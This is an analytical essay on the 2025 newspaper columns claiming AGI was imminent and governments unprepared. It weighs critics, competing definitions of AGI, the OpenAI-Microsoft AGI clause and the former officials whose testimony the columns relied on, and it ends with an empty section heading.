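# The 2025 newspaper columns that said AGI was imminent and governments were unprepared

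## The March 2025 columns and their background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Researchers disagree about that definition, and at least as much about when such a system might exist.

In March 2025 three writers at The New York Times told readers that AGI was probably only a few years away and that governments were not ready for it. They were Ezra Klein, an opinion columnist who hosts the podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*; Kevin Roose, the technology columnist; and Thomas Friedman, the foreign affairs columnist. Klein made his case in an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had been special adviser for AI in Joe Biden's White House until Biden's term ended in January.

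### Three columns in three weeks

The New York Times published Klein's interview with Buchanan on 4 March under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". In the notes to the podcast episode, Klein put the arrival of AGI "just a couple of years" off, within Donald Trump's term. He said he had been hearing this from staff at AI labs (the companies that build the most capable models), researchers who follow the labs' work, and former White House officials. Many of them, including Buchanan, had called him over the previous couple of months to convey the urgency. Klein chose Buchanan for the show because he had no connection to an AI lab and had spent years at the centre of AI policymaking. Although the headline is in the present tense, Buchanan had served in the previous government.

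In his introduction to the interview, Klein asked listeners to think again if they had been telling themselves that none of this was coming. He saw "a good chance" that, in hindsight, AI would be the thing that mattered about the period. He also conceded that people were unprepared partly because nobody could say what preparing would involve. Nobody knew how labour markets would respond, which country would get there first, or what AGI would mean for war.

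Roose followed on 14 March, writing that developments in AI were "bigger than most people understand". Camille Bromley, interviewing the technology critic Max Read about the columns for the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), summarised Roose's piece as a warning that journalists, institutions and ordinary citizens were underestimating AGI. Later that month, Friedman quoted Roose as expecting full AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027 but possibly as soon as this year".

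Friedman's column, from Beijing, appeared on 25 March. In the version syndicated in the Oman Observer, *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), he called the birth of AGI "an earthshaking event" and told Trump and Xi Jinping to meet at once and agree on how to control it. He set a higher bar for AGI than Klein did, describing a system at least as smart as the smartest human and able to learn and act on its own. For the timing he relied on his colleague Roose and on Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, who told him that a "new species" of superintelligent machine would probably be born before Trump left office. The three columns are therefore not three independent findings, since Friedman took one of his dates from Roose's column of eleven days earlier.

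### Four separate claims

Read together, the columns sound like a single message. They contain four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others:

- AGI is near. Klein's sources put it two to three years away, Roose (as Friedman quoted him) named 2026 or 2027, and Mundie expected it before Trump's term ends in January 2029.
- It will matter more than most other news, including the wars, tariffs and government cuts that filled the front pages that month.
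- Governments are unprepared for it.
- Preparation should start now.

Only the first of these is a forecast about technology. The evidence on it includes testimony, model performance and surveys of researchers, while the evidence on the third is what governments did and failed to do. Judging the second requires comparing AI with everything else going on in the world, which is hard to settle in the middle of events. In CJR's interview, Read declined to make the bet, doubting that people looking back in fifty or a hundred years would rank chatbots above a second Cold War or "the dismantling of the American state".

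Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of the AI companies' forecasts, supported preparing for AGI even though he doubted the short timelines. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, he agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but objected that Klein had called it imminent "with too much certainty". Three months earlier, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but would not bet the entire species on it. He thought even a five percent chance that he was wrong was reason enough to move immediately. The world needs a global treaty on AI, he wrote, and treaties tend to take about a decade, so work begun in 2025 would finish around 2035. By that reasoning, someone who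 expects AGI in ten years should be about as keen to start as someone who expects it in two.

The same reasoning does not defend the fourth claim against Klein's own concession. If nobody knows what preparing would involve, "start now" is empty advice until somebody names the measures. Friedman named some, and Klein asked Buchanan what they should be, so the claim has to be judged on particular proposals.

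The AI Now Institute also challenges the claim of unpreparedness. In *The AGI Mythology*, it cites Klein's interview and argues that Washington, under both Biden and Trump, had made itself "chief enabler" of the American AI firms through investment, executive authority and a refusal to regulate. The institute and Klein could both be right, since a government can be busy with AI and still be unready for its effects.

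### The pieces that led up to March

Friedman had published much the same argument five months earlier, as a reason to vote for Kamala Harris. The Oman Observer's *A Harris presidency Is the only way to stay ahead of AI* (2024) reprints his column of 29 October 2024, a week before the election. He wrote in the opening paragraph that AGI was "likely to emerge in the next four years". He argued that the next president would have to assemble a global coalition to govern machines smarter than their makers, and that Harris was up to this but Trump was temperamentally unfit for it. His main source was again Mundie, who was more cautious than Friedman. Mundie told him it was "quite conceivable" that "polymathic" AGI, meaning a system that masters many fields and sees patterns across them, would arrive in three to five years.

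Friedman disclosed that he had had "tutorials" with Mundie and that Mundie still advised Microsoft, which had a large financial stake in AI. Two days later, David Levi Strauss wrote in The Brooklyn Rail's *Dispatch 30* (2024) that Friedman was taking his cues on AGI largely from Mundie, and that Mundie had a book on the subject coming out the next month, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the late Henry Kissinger.

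After Harris lost, Friedman made the same argument to Trump in *Mr. Trump, do you realise how much the world has changed*, published on 26 November 2024, writing that AGI was "probably coming on Trump's watch". He listed it with Iran's military defeats and Israel's new direction among the things Trump had not faced in his first term. He took an estimate of three to five years from new sources, scientists at a Google DeepMind conference, and predicted that adapting to AGI would be a central theme of the 2028 election. After a trip to China that December, Friedman, in *What I learned most from my trip to China*, listed runaway AI with climate change and spreading disorder as the three epochal challenges of the time. The Beijing column of March 2025 was therefore the latest in a series, and its thesis had hardly changed despite the new president and new sources.

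Casey Newton writes the technology newsletter Platformer and co-hosts the podcast *Hard Fork* with Roose. In late November 2024 the two spent a weekend at the Curve, a Berkeley conference of engineers, safety researchers, academics and people who had worked in government. On 5 December Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer, the essay that most of the later arguments refer back to. He divided critics of AI into two camps. Those outside the industry, posting on social networks and in newsletters, tended to think that AI "is fake and sucks", while those who worked on the technology or studied it closely tended to think it was real and dangerous. Newton sided with the second camp.

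Newton's evidence that AI was "real" was mostly commercial and practical. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. The technology industry planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure in the coming year, and although investors sometimes misjudge a whole sector, Newton took spending on that scale as a sign that they had seen something. He also kept a file of surprising uses: a bank that had halved its customers' losses to scams, a system that detected tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice, and another that pieced together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. All of this counts against the idea that AI is a fraud, but very little of it bears on whether AGI is close. Newton seems to have known this. He wrote that no one could be sure the models then in development would reach superintelligence, and he ended by asking readers to plan for a world in which AI kept improving with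 more computing power and data. That request was a good deal more modest than what Klein and Roose wrote three months later.

The sharpest part of the essay is about Marcus. For years he had published questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 and then GPT-3 got wrong, and by the time Newton looked back at them, GPT-4 had answered them all correctly. Newton wrote that critics were "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while the people building it kept raising the ceiling. Marcus told Newton by email that the companies had trained newer models on the published examples, and that the models often still missed slight variations. In his view, fixing one error is different from building a system that no longer makes errors of that kind.

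Other skeptics objected to Newton's division into two camps. Marcus replied the next day that he had always said AGI would come, just not soon. He also called the two camps a false choice, since a stupid machine can be dangerous too if it produces propaganda, or picks targets for a weapon while getting its facts wrong. Willison (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, reported that Benjamin Riley had counted at least nine kinds of AI skeptic where Newton had seen one. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, described his own position as "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured", which fits neither camp. The critics had the better argument on this point, and the division needs revising because it doesn't fit Marcus, its leading example. Newton himself admitted partway through the essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

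Nate Silver, the election forecaster, made the argument political in "It's time to come to grips with AI", published on 27 January 2025, where he complained that the American left was "totally out to lunch" on the issue. He pointed out that Bernie Sanders had mentioned AI in a single tweet and that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's concern amounted to one tweet about deepfakes. He found left-wing intellectuals smugly dismissive. Silver is the only writer in the group who later assessed his own work. In *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review*, at the end of 2025, he granted that the post could read as "slightly too confident", because his expected timelines for AI had lengthened a little over the year. He had also watched ChatGPT play comically bad poker that May, which led him to discount an extremely fast takeoff. He kept his main point, which did not depend on AGI, that even at the 10th percentile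 of reasonable expectations AI would affect society far more than the word "chatbot" suggests.

### Hype, backlash, and a backlash to the backlash

Max Read linked these pieces in his newsletter in the same week as Klein's interview, before Roose and Friedman had published. He argued that public debate about AI had been through two cycles and was entering a third. The first was a hype cycle that ran from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 through most of 2023, when the loudest commentators promised upheaval within months. Read quoted one post that gave the weakest third of workers in computer-based jobs 24 months. The upheaval did not come that quickly, and many of the most visible AI products were bad. In the backlash that followed, AI became a symbol of an overly powerful industry, and people who admitted to using it, particularly in creative work, were heavily criticized. Read placed Newton,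 Silver and Klein in the third cycle, a reaction against that backlash.

Read then asked whom these writers were answering, and found it hard to say. Newton named Marcus but partly withdrew the charge, Silver seemed to be responding to two tweets, and Klein named nobody. Read pointed out that rigorous critics of AI existed, and that the columns mostly ignored them and responded to a dismissive mood on social media. Roose had complained that same week of a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously". The writers presented themselves as a beleaguered minority, though they held some of the most prominent positions in American journalism. In CJR's April interview, Read told Bromley that the leading technology columnists at the biggest American papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics" and that the Times had been "a huge driver" of the latest hype.

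Read's question has a partial answer. Silver said outright that he was addressing the left, and Bromley read the whole group as calling on progressive journalists and policymakers in particular. The columnists therefore had an audience in mind, even if they named no opponent. A writer who argues against a general mood may still be right about the facts, so Read's question is a much stronger criticism of the quality of the debate than of any forecast made in it.

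Read was not hostile to the shift, and his reasons for it are more useful than his complaint. He put little weight on rumours from people inside the industry, who had been saying for years that AGI was about to arrive. He traced some of the new enthusiasm to Deep Research, a tool OpenAI had released in February to search the web and write long reports, and to similar products from Google and xAI. He thought the reports' length and confident tone made them look more authoritative than they were. But he also granted that chatbots had become much more reliable since 2022, and that many people with no stake in AI had found legitimate uses for them. He used them himself to clean up audio transcripts, and smug dismissals of the technology annoyed him.

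Read did not accept the claim about AGI, however. At its broadest, he wrote, the new position was that AI is powerful and useful, that a lot of money is going into it, and that people should take it seriously. Almost nobody he cites would dispute that. AGI within two or three years is a far stronger claim, and the March columnists moved freely between the two. Klein did so within a few sentences when he told doubters that much of what he was describing was "already here". A reader persuaded that Deep Research writes a decent report has accepted only the weaker claim.

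### Spring 2025 and after

On 1 April, Joshua Rothman published "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" in The New Yorker, urging people outside the technology industry to join the discussion. He described an AI's analysis of a property question in a passage quoted by the blogger jsr6720 in *AI use amongst non technology people*. Rothman thought a real-estate lawyer might have done better, but not in three minutes or for two hundred dollars. The AI had made a few errors, including overestimating the property's size, and corrected them once he pointed them out. The blogger was unconvinced and thought it foolish to rely on a language model when deciding whether to sell a home. Rothman also made his case on the magazine's radio programme, in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*. In May the Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher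 who had just published a scenario in which AI overtakes its makers within a few years.

Read believed that other establishment publications had taken much the same attitude as the Times, though he named none. Through syndication, the Oman Observer ran Friedman's columns of October and March, and The Nightly in Australia ran the one from November. Xiao (2025) replied to the March column from Tsinghua University in Beijing, in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, dated 21 April. Xiao accepted that the two countries urgently needed to cooperate on AI but doubted that they had the trust to do it.

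Later in 2025, Friedman proposed in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* that the two rivals regulate AI together, and imagined a reader asking whether he was crazy. He said he had "relied heavily" on Mundie's thinking and considered him a partner in forming the thesis. By September, Maureen Dowd, a Times columnist best known for writing about politicians, had also raised the alarm. Picciano (2025) recorded her column, "We're All Going to Die — Soonish!", on his blog the day after it appeared.

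## What the columns meant by AGI and whether the claim can be tested

Klein and Friedman used different definitions of AGI. In the interview, Buchanan gave Klein what he called a canonical definition, "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do", which Read quoted drily. Friedman's definition was more demanding. In his column, as reprinted in the Oman Observer, AGI is a single system that masters mathematics, physics, biology, poetry and other fields as well as the smartest humans do, and sees connections between them that no human polymath could. Craig Mundie had described this to him as a "new species", and thought people would have to learn to coexist and "ultimately coevolve" with it.

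Buchanan compares the machine with "a human", presumably a competent one, and the word "almost" means it can fail at some things. Friedman compares it with the best human in every field at once, a standard no person has ever met. A system that could replace average accountants, paralegals and programmers would have made good progress toward AGI by Buchanan's definition but would still be far from it by Friedman's.

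Part of the trouble is that generality and ability are separate, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, explained to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks many people who talk about AGI now mean superintelligence. Friedman seems to be one of them. Jon Lindsay, who teaches international security at Georgia Tech, put the chance of AGI by 2027, or even 2041, at "approximately zero" in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He meant much the same thing by AGI, a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, so his estimate counts against Friedman's forecast much more than against Klein's.

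### Three predictions under one name

Elmer-DeWitt's *Kevin Roose has seen the future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Roose's forecast that very soon, probably in 2026 or 2027, "one or more A.I. companies will claim they've created an artificial general intelligence". Friedman kept the years when he quoted it but dropped the companies and their claim, which turned a forecast about what companies would say into one about what machines would do. He also attached the forecast to his own, much higher standard for AGI.

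A third prediction, between these two, is that very capable systems will exist but fall short of AGI. The columns rarely distinguished the three predictions, although different observations would confirm or refute each one.

| Prediction | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company will announce AGI (Roose) | A public claim by an AI company | No such claim | End of 2027 |
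| Very capable systems short of AGI will exist | Systems that do skilled work in many fields but have gaps a competent person lacks | Models that stay at about their early 2025 level | None given; March 2028 is a fair one |
| AGI will exist, by Buchanan's definition (Klein) | A wide sample of cognitive work in which competent people beat the system only at scattered tasks | Whole kinds of cognitive work that ordinary people still do better | March 2028 |
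| AGI will exist, by Friedman's definition (Friedman, Mundie) | A single system that equals the leading specialists in every field | Any major field in which the specialists are still ahead | January 2029, when Trump's term ends |

Roose's forecast has come true, or very nearly. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the same briefing that Brockman, asked whether this was a formal declaration, replied that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Roose's forecast required only a claim, and Brockman made one when he welcomed the press to "the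 AGI era" at the product launch, though a strict judge could still require a statement in the company's own name. This was also the easiest of the predictions to fulfil, because OpenAI could have made the claim at any time.

The middle prediction has held up better than the ones before and after it. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs puzzle games to measure how far AI still is from AGI, defines AGI as the ability to pick up any human skill as efficiently as people do. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of the levels in the foundation's latest set of games. The foundation still declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

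Klein's own forecast remains open. Its window runs from March 2027 to March 2028, and because of the word "almost", a single counterexample would not refute it. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right that there are some. But Walsh was asking whether Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities, and Buchanan's "almost any" allows a few such failures. The definition sets no limit on how many, and in 2028 that could easily decide whether Klein's readers think he was right.

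### No agreed test

Read complained in March 2025 that AGI had no universal test and no accepted definition that wasn't circular, and he thought it never could have one. He sees intelligence as a social and cultural concept whose meaning keeps shifting, so in his view there is no objective threshold for a machine to cross. He asked whether a writer who says "AGI is coming soon" means the birth of a superintelligence, a computer that does email jobs, or the moment when AI companies stop losing money.

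He objected even more to how the word leads people to imagine change. Businesses and governments adopt AI gradually and had been doing so for years, but talk of AGI reduces this to a single event, with frantic preparation before it and helplessness after. People imagine Dr Frankenstein throwing the switch, he told CJR. Brockman has since partly agreed. Fortune (2026) reported his view that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted.

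Read's first complaint goes a little too far, because people have proposed many tests, even though they haven't agreed on one. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), by Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott, describes a proposal that Khoja helped to write. By its measure, models in October 2025 were already about halfway to AGI, and the rest would take mostly ordinary research and engineering. But a system can pass one proposed test and fail another, and no authority exists to choose between them.

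### The hundred-billion-dollar definition

Read's best example was a contract clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its successive versions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had privately agreed on a firmer definition, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

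This definition was barely verifiable, though Read called it one of the only verifiable ones around. OpenAI's systems needed only the "capability" to earn the money, and its board had "reasonable discretion" to declare that they had that capability.

The clause lasted only until April 2026. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would still end once the panel confirmed it. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI had not changed. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) published new terms that do not mention AGI. Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and the payments run to 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause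 had ended, and The Decoder also reported its removal.

So when Brockman announced the AGI era four months later, neither the licence nor the payments depended on it. This removes one of Read's worries, that journalists who treated AGI as real were helping OpenAI towards a declaration that would free it from Microsoft. But it strengthens his doubts about the definition, because the two companies had a dollar figure, a plan for a panel of experts and strong reasons to get the matter right, and they still chose calendar dates instead.

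### A milestone or a printing press

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, think the dispute over definitions comes from the deeper mistake of treating AGI as a milestone. They published *AGI is not a milestone* on AI Snake Oil in May 2025, after OpenAI's model o3 had set off an earlier round of the same dispute. They asked why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when somebody had built it. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, because nobody could miss the explosion and the bomb affected the war at once. They expect that the arrival of AGI won't be obvious and won't have immediate effects.

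They sort the definitions by what each one measures:

- *Effects on the world.* OpenAI's charter is the usual example. Nobody can check such a definition in a laboratory, because whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people.
- *What goes on inside the system*, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe this well, and engineers keep building systems that pass the behavioural tests meant to stand in for it.
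- *Scores on benchmarks*, the most common kind. Developers can train a model to beat a benchmark without making it useful for anything else.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of it gives businesses and governments no reason to act. The first conclusion has held up well, since experts who looked at Astra in September 2026 could not agree on what they were seeing. The second depends on a separate belief that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computing did. If firms and governments adopt it much faster, there will be very little time to prepare, even though AGI will be just as hard to identify.

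Kapoor and Narayanan also admit an exception, which is that AI systems might learn to improve themselves without limit. They want early-warning systems for this, though they don't think any definition of AGI would capture it. Brockman's colleague Aidan Clark may have given the most important news on this point at Astra's launch when he said that earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI release. Siegler thought this work, if it keeps accelerating, arguably mattered far more than any declaration of AGI.

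In a 2025 paper in Science, the political scientist Henry Farrell and his co-authors argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, not minds advancing towards the human level. Read, who admires the paper, told CJR that they see a language model as something like the printing press, a new way to store and compress human knowledge, but one that people can also put questions to. On this view, the columnists' dates for AGI make no sense, because language models, like printing, are not on a path to general intelligence.

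The AI Now Institute attributes a stronger claim to Farrell and other scholars, that large models cannot create and can only reflect or remix what people have already made. That looks hard to defend now that Astra has worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and invented its own shorthand for them. But the comparison with printing doesn't depend on that claim, because the press changed the world without being intelligent. Read thought the best argument for AI as the story of the age was that somebody had built the next printing press. A reader can set aside the idea of AGI entirely and still accept Klein's claim that AI will matter more than the rest of the news.

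### Who says it has arrived

Even if these critics are right that the threshold for AGI is vague, the trend behind it can still be real. Astra is far more capable than GPT-3 was in 2020, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. This supports the columns' general direction but does little to support their dates. A forecast of "two to three years" can be tested only against a clear definition of AGI, and even people who believe that AGI is here define it in very different ways.

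The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan dates the arrival of AGI to 2020. He argued in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026) that the important word is "general", and that OpenAI's researchers achieved AGI when they showed GPT-3 doing many language tasks better than models trained specifically for them. Sloan also had a tactical motive for saying so, because once everybody agrees that AGI exists, the industry can no longer promise that a little more money will bring utopia, and people can start asking what the technology is for. Agüera y Arcas also argued that AGI came with language models, in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford. If they are right, Klein was predicting something that had already happened.

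Others date AGI's arrival to 2026 or give no date. OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, suggested in an August conversation that society might have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra, wrote "AGI has arrived" in the week after the launch (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

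People who deny the claim are just as divided. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that on the public evidence she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. She also objected to the standard in OpenAI's charter, since what counts as "economically valuable" work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The launch did not include one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*.

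Two researchers who took up the idea of AGI long before the companies did are also unconvinced. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet, and would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast at about the time the company's president was welcoming reporters to the AGI era.

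## Testimony from AI companies and former White House officials

Klein thought AGI was near mainly because well-placed people kept telling him so. In a passage that Read quotes, he said that "person after person" had been coming to him saying, "We're about to get to artificial general intelligence". Roose had been hearing much the same thing socially, and wrote a few months before his column that twice in one month somebody at a party had asked him, "are you feeling the AGI?"

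Besides these conversations, Klein mentioned a good experience with Deep Research, and Marcus complained that Klein never fully explained what else had convinced him. Klein's view had changed considerably. Two years earlier he had said on a podcast that much of what language models wrote was "surprisingly hollow", and had likened it to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning content with no real relationship to the truth. If testimony changed his mind, the strength of his case depends largely on how much the people he spoke to knew that others didn't, and on whether they had formed their opinions independently.

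### What lab leaders said in public

The heads of the labs were making similar claims publicly that winter, though often in more careful words than the columns used. On 5 January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME reported that the company was beginning to turn its attention to superintelligence. But Altman's post gave no timeline for building AGI, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. The closest he came was predicting that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

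Two weeks later Altman told OpenAI's admirers to lower their expectations. According to Fortune (2025), rumours had spread that the company had already achieved AGI, after some fans read hints of it into posts by OpenAI employees. The mood in San Francisco that month came partly from those posts.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a February statement on the Paris AI summit, which the company published, that AI would come to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected this "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Roose named the same two years a month later, but wrote "probably" rather than "possibly".

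Friedman had heard a longer estimate at Google DeepMind, the lab Demis Hassabis runs. It was three to five years, which put AGI between late 2027 and late 2029. Klein's "two to three years" falls near the early end of that range.

### Buchanan's forecast and his reasons for it

Because lab leaders sell AI, Klein brought on Ben Buchanan, whom he presented as having no connection to a lab. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*, he worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, was the special adviser responsible for coordinating the administration's actions on AI, and has written three books on AI, cybersecurity and national security. Readers might also expect an official with that job to know secrets, and the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming" encouraged them to think that he did.

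Buchanan gave reasons that were already public. Towards the end of the interview, Klein said that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was landing in "a two- to three-year time frame". Buchanan did not give a number of years himself in his answer. He said a person could, without contradiction, have no 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028 and still "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology was coming "pretty soon".

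Buchanan also called for "intellectual humility", and Marcus, who quotes the exchange, welcomed this as gentle pushback against Klein's certainty about when AGI would arrive. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Marcus had misread the remark, and that Buchanan was mostly unsure about what the government should do. Marcus conceded that Klein might be right. The wording favours Klein, since Buchanan treated the technology's arrival as something people could predict from a graph, but thought nobody had a plan for it.

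He explained the graph in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He formed his conviction between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the "scaling laws" of AI. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that describes how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as the model gets larger and trains on more data with more computing power. The curve is smooth, so a lab can extend it to estimate how well a much bigger model will predict text before paying to train it.

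Buchanan gave the most credit to a 2020 paper by Amodei and colleagues who later founded Anthropic. GPT-3, released that May, gave him more evidence that large investments in AI would make it more capable. That summer he argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington was focusing too much on data and too little on computing power. He told ChinaTalk that the scaling laws had held in the five years since.

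Even if the scaling laws keep holding, they do not give a date for AGI. They relate computing power to prediction error, but do not show how low the error must be for a model to do a lawyer's job. To predict "AGI by 2027" from them, a forecaster also has to judge which abilities will appear at which point and which abilities count as AGI. Buchanan's lines on the graph are good support for expecting much better models soon, but Klein's forecast of two to three years required both of those judgments.

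Buchanan was pleased with his record, but the hypotheses he said had come true were about the importance of AI to national security and of computing power to AI. Among the most important questions, he still thought, were how good AI would get and when. He saw no sign of progress slowing, and his favourite evidence was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a better way to multiply matrices, a core operation in training AI. He took this as the best sign yet that AI could speed up its own development. But he said he would never advise a nation to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", and that the chip export controls he had worked on were sound policy whether or not AGI was coming.

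As the president's adviser on AI, he had some private information. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to make companies hand over the results of their safety tests. But he told ChinaTalk that for basically his whole time in the White House, the models were not accessible on government computers, even on unclassified networks, so he had less opportunity to use them at work than a newspaper columnist with a subscription.

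### Buchanan's work for Anthropic

Buchanan did go on to advise an AI lab. On 30 May, less than three months after Klein's interview, Albergotti (2025) reported in the Semafor news article *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Buchanan was an adviser to Anthropic and had been working for it "on safety and other issues". Buchanan himself disclosed on ChinaTalk that he did some advising for Anthropic and for other AI and cybersecurity companies.

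Albergotti did not report when the work began, so Klein's description of Buchanan may have been accurate at the time. Buchanan also could not have gotten his opinion from the job, because he had been making the argument about computing power since 2020. Still, it would have been useful for listeners in March to know that he would be advising Amodei's company by the end of May.

Buchanan had links to the people around Anthropic before he took the job. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced them through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank where he ran a project on AI and cybersecurity. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was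 also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. At about the same time, CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House, where he then hired Buchanan under a law that lets the government borrow academics. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. The article includes no evidence that Moskovitz or CSET told him what to think, and it acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, which seems the likelier explanation here. Still, Buchanan was less of an outsider than Klein's listeners would have assumed, because he, his think tank's main funder and Anthropic's founders all took rapid progress in AI very seriously before he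 entered government.

Other officials also joined AI companies. Albergotti reported that Anthropic had hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra from the Biden administration. Chhabra and Buchanan had both belonged to the small White House group that pushed for the chip controls. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted more than a hundred senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry by August 2026, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The project campaigns against such moves and defines the industry broadly, including chip makers and lobbying firms. Even so, the hires show a growing overlap between lab staff and former White House officials, whom Klein had cited as if they were separate groups.

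### Jake Sullivan's warnings

Like Buchanan, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned about AI as he left government, doing so twice in his last eight days in office. The Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) describes a White House briefing on 13 January at which a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to American security. Sullivan said China or Russia would be the easy answers but chose AI, citing the "breathtaking speed" with which it was going to transform the world.

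Days later Sullivan phoned the columnists at Axios. Their column, *Behind the Curtain* (2025), reports that he warned that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America won the race. The column is full of phrases like "God-like powers", but most are the columnists' own, and Sullivan's quoted words are calmer. He said that if the United States failed to manage AI, the result could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", with powerful weapons in many more hands, large job losses and a flood of misinformation. He added that he was not "an AI doomer". The column gives no date for AGI.

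Sullivan was more specific in August 2025, when the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution asked how soon he expected powerful AI. He said its arrival within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility", and that governments should plan on that basis. He added that he did not think it was inevitable, or certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. Some "super smart people" expected it very soon, he said, while others thought several things had to happen first and might take a long time.

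As national security adviser, Sullivan had met the heads of all the leading labs, technologists who were skeptical of AI, investors, and academics. When he read *AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, he passed it around and called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists told him it was totally credible, and others thought it less so. This is a much better way to collect testimony than waiting for worried people to call, and it led Sullivan to a weaker conclusion than Klein's.

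Sullivan's testimony was not fully independent of Buchanan's, though. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his advantage in the White House had been explaining AI to people who had the whole world to manage, and he named Sullivan as one of them. Sullivan therefore learned part of what he knew from Buchanan, who had drawn much of his confidence from a paper by Amodei.

### What five witnesses are worth

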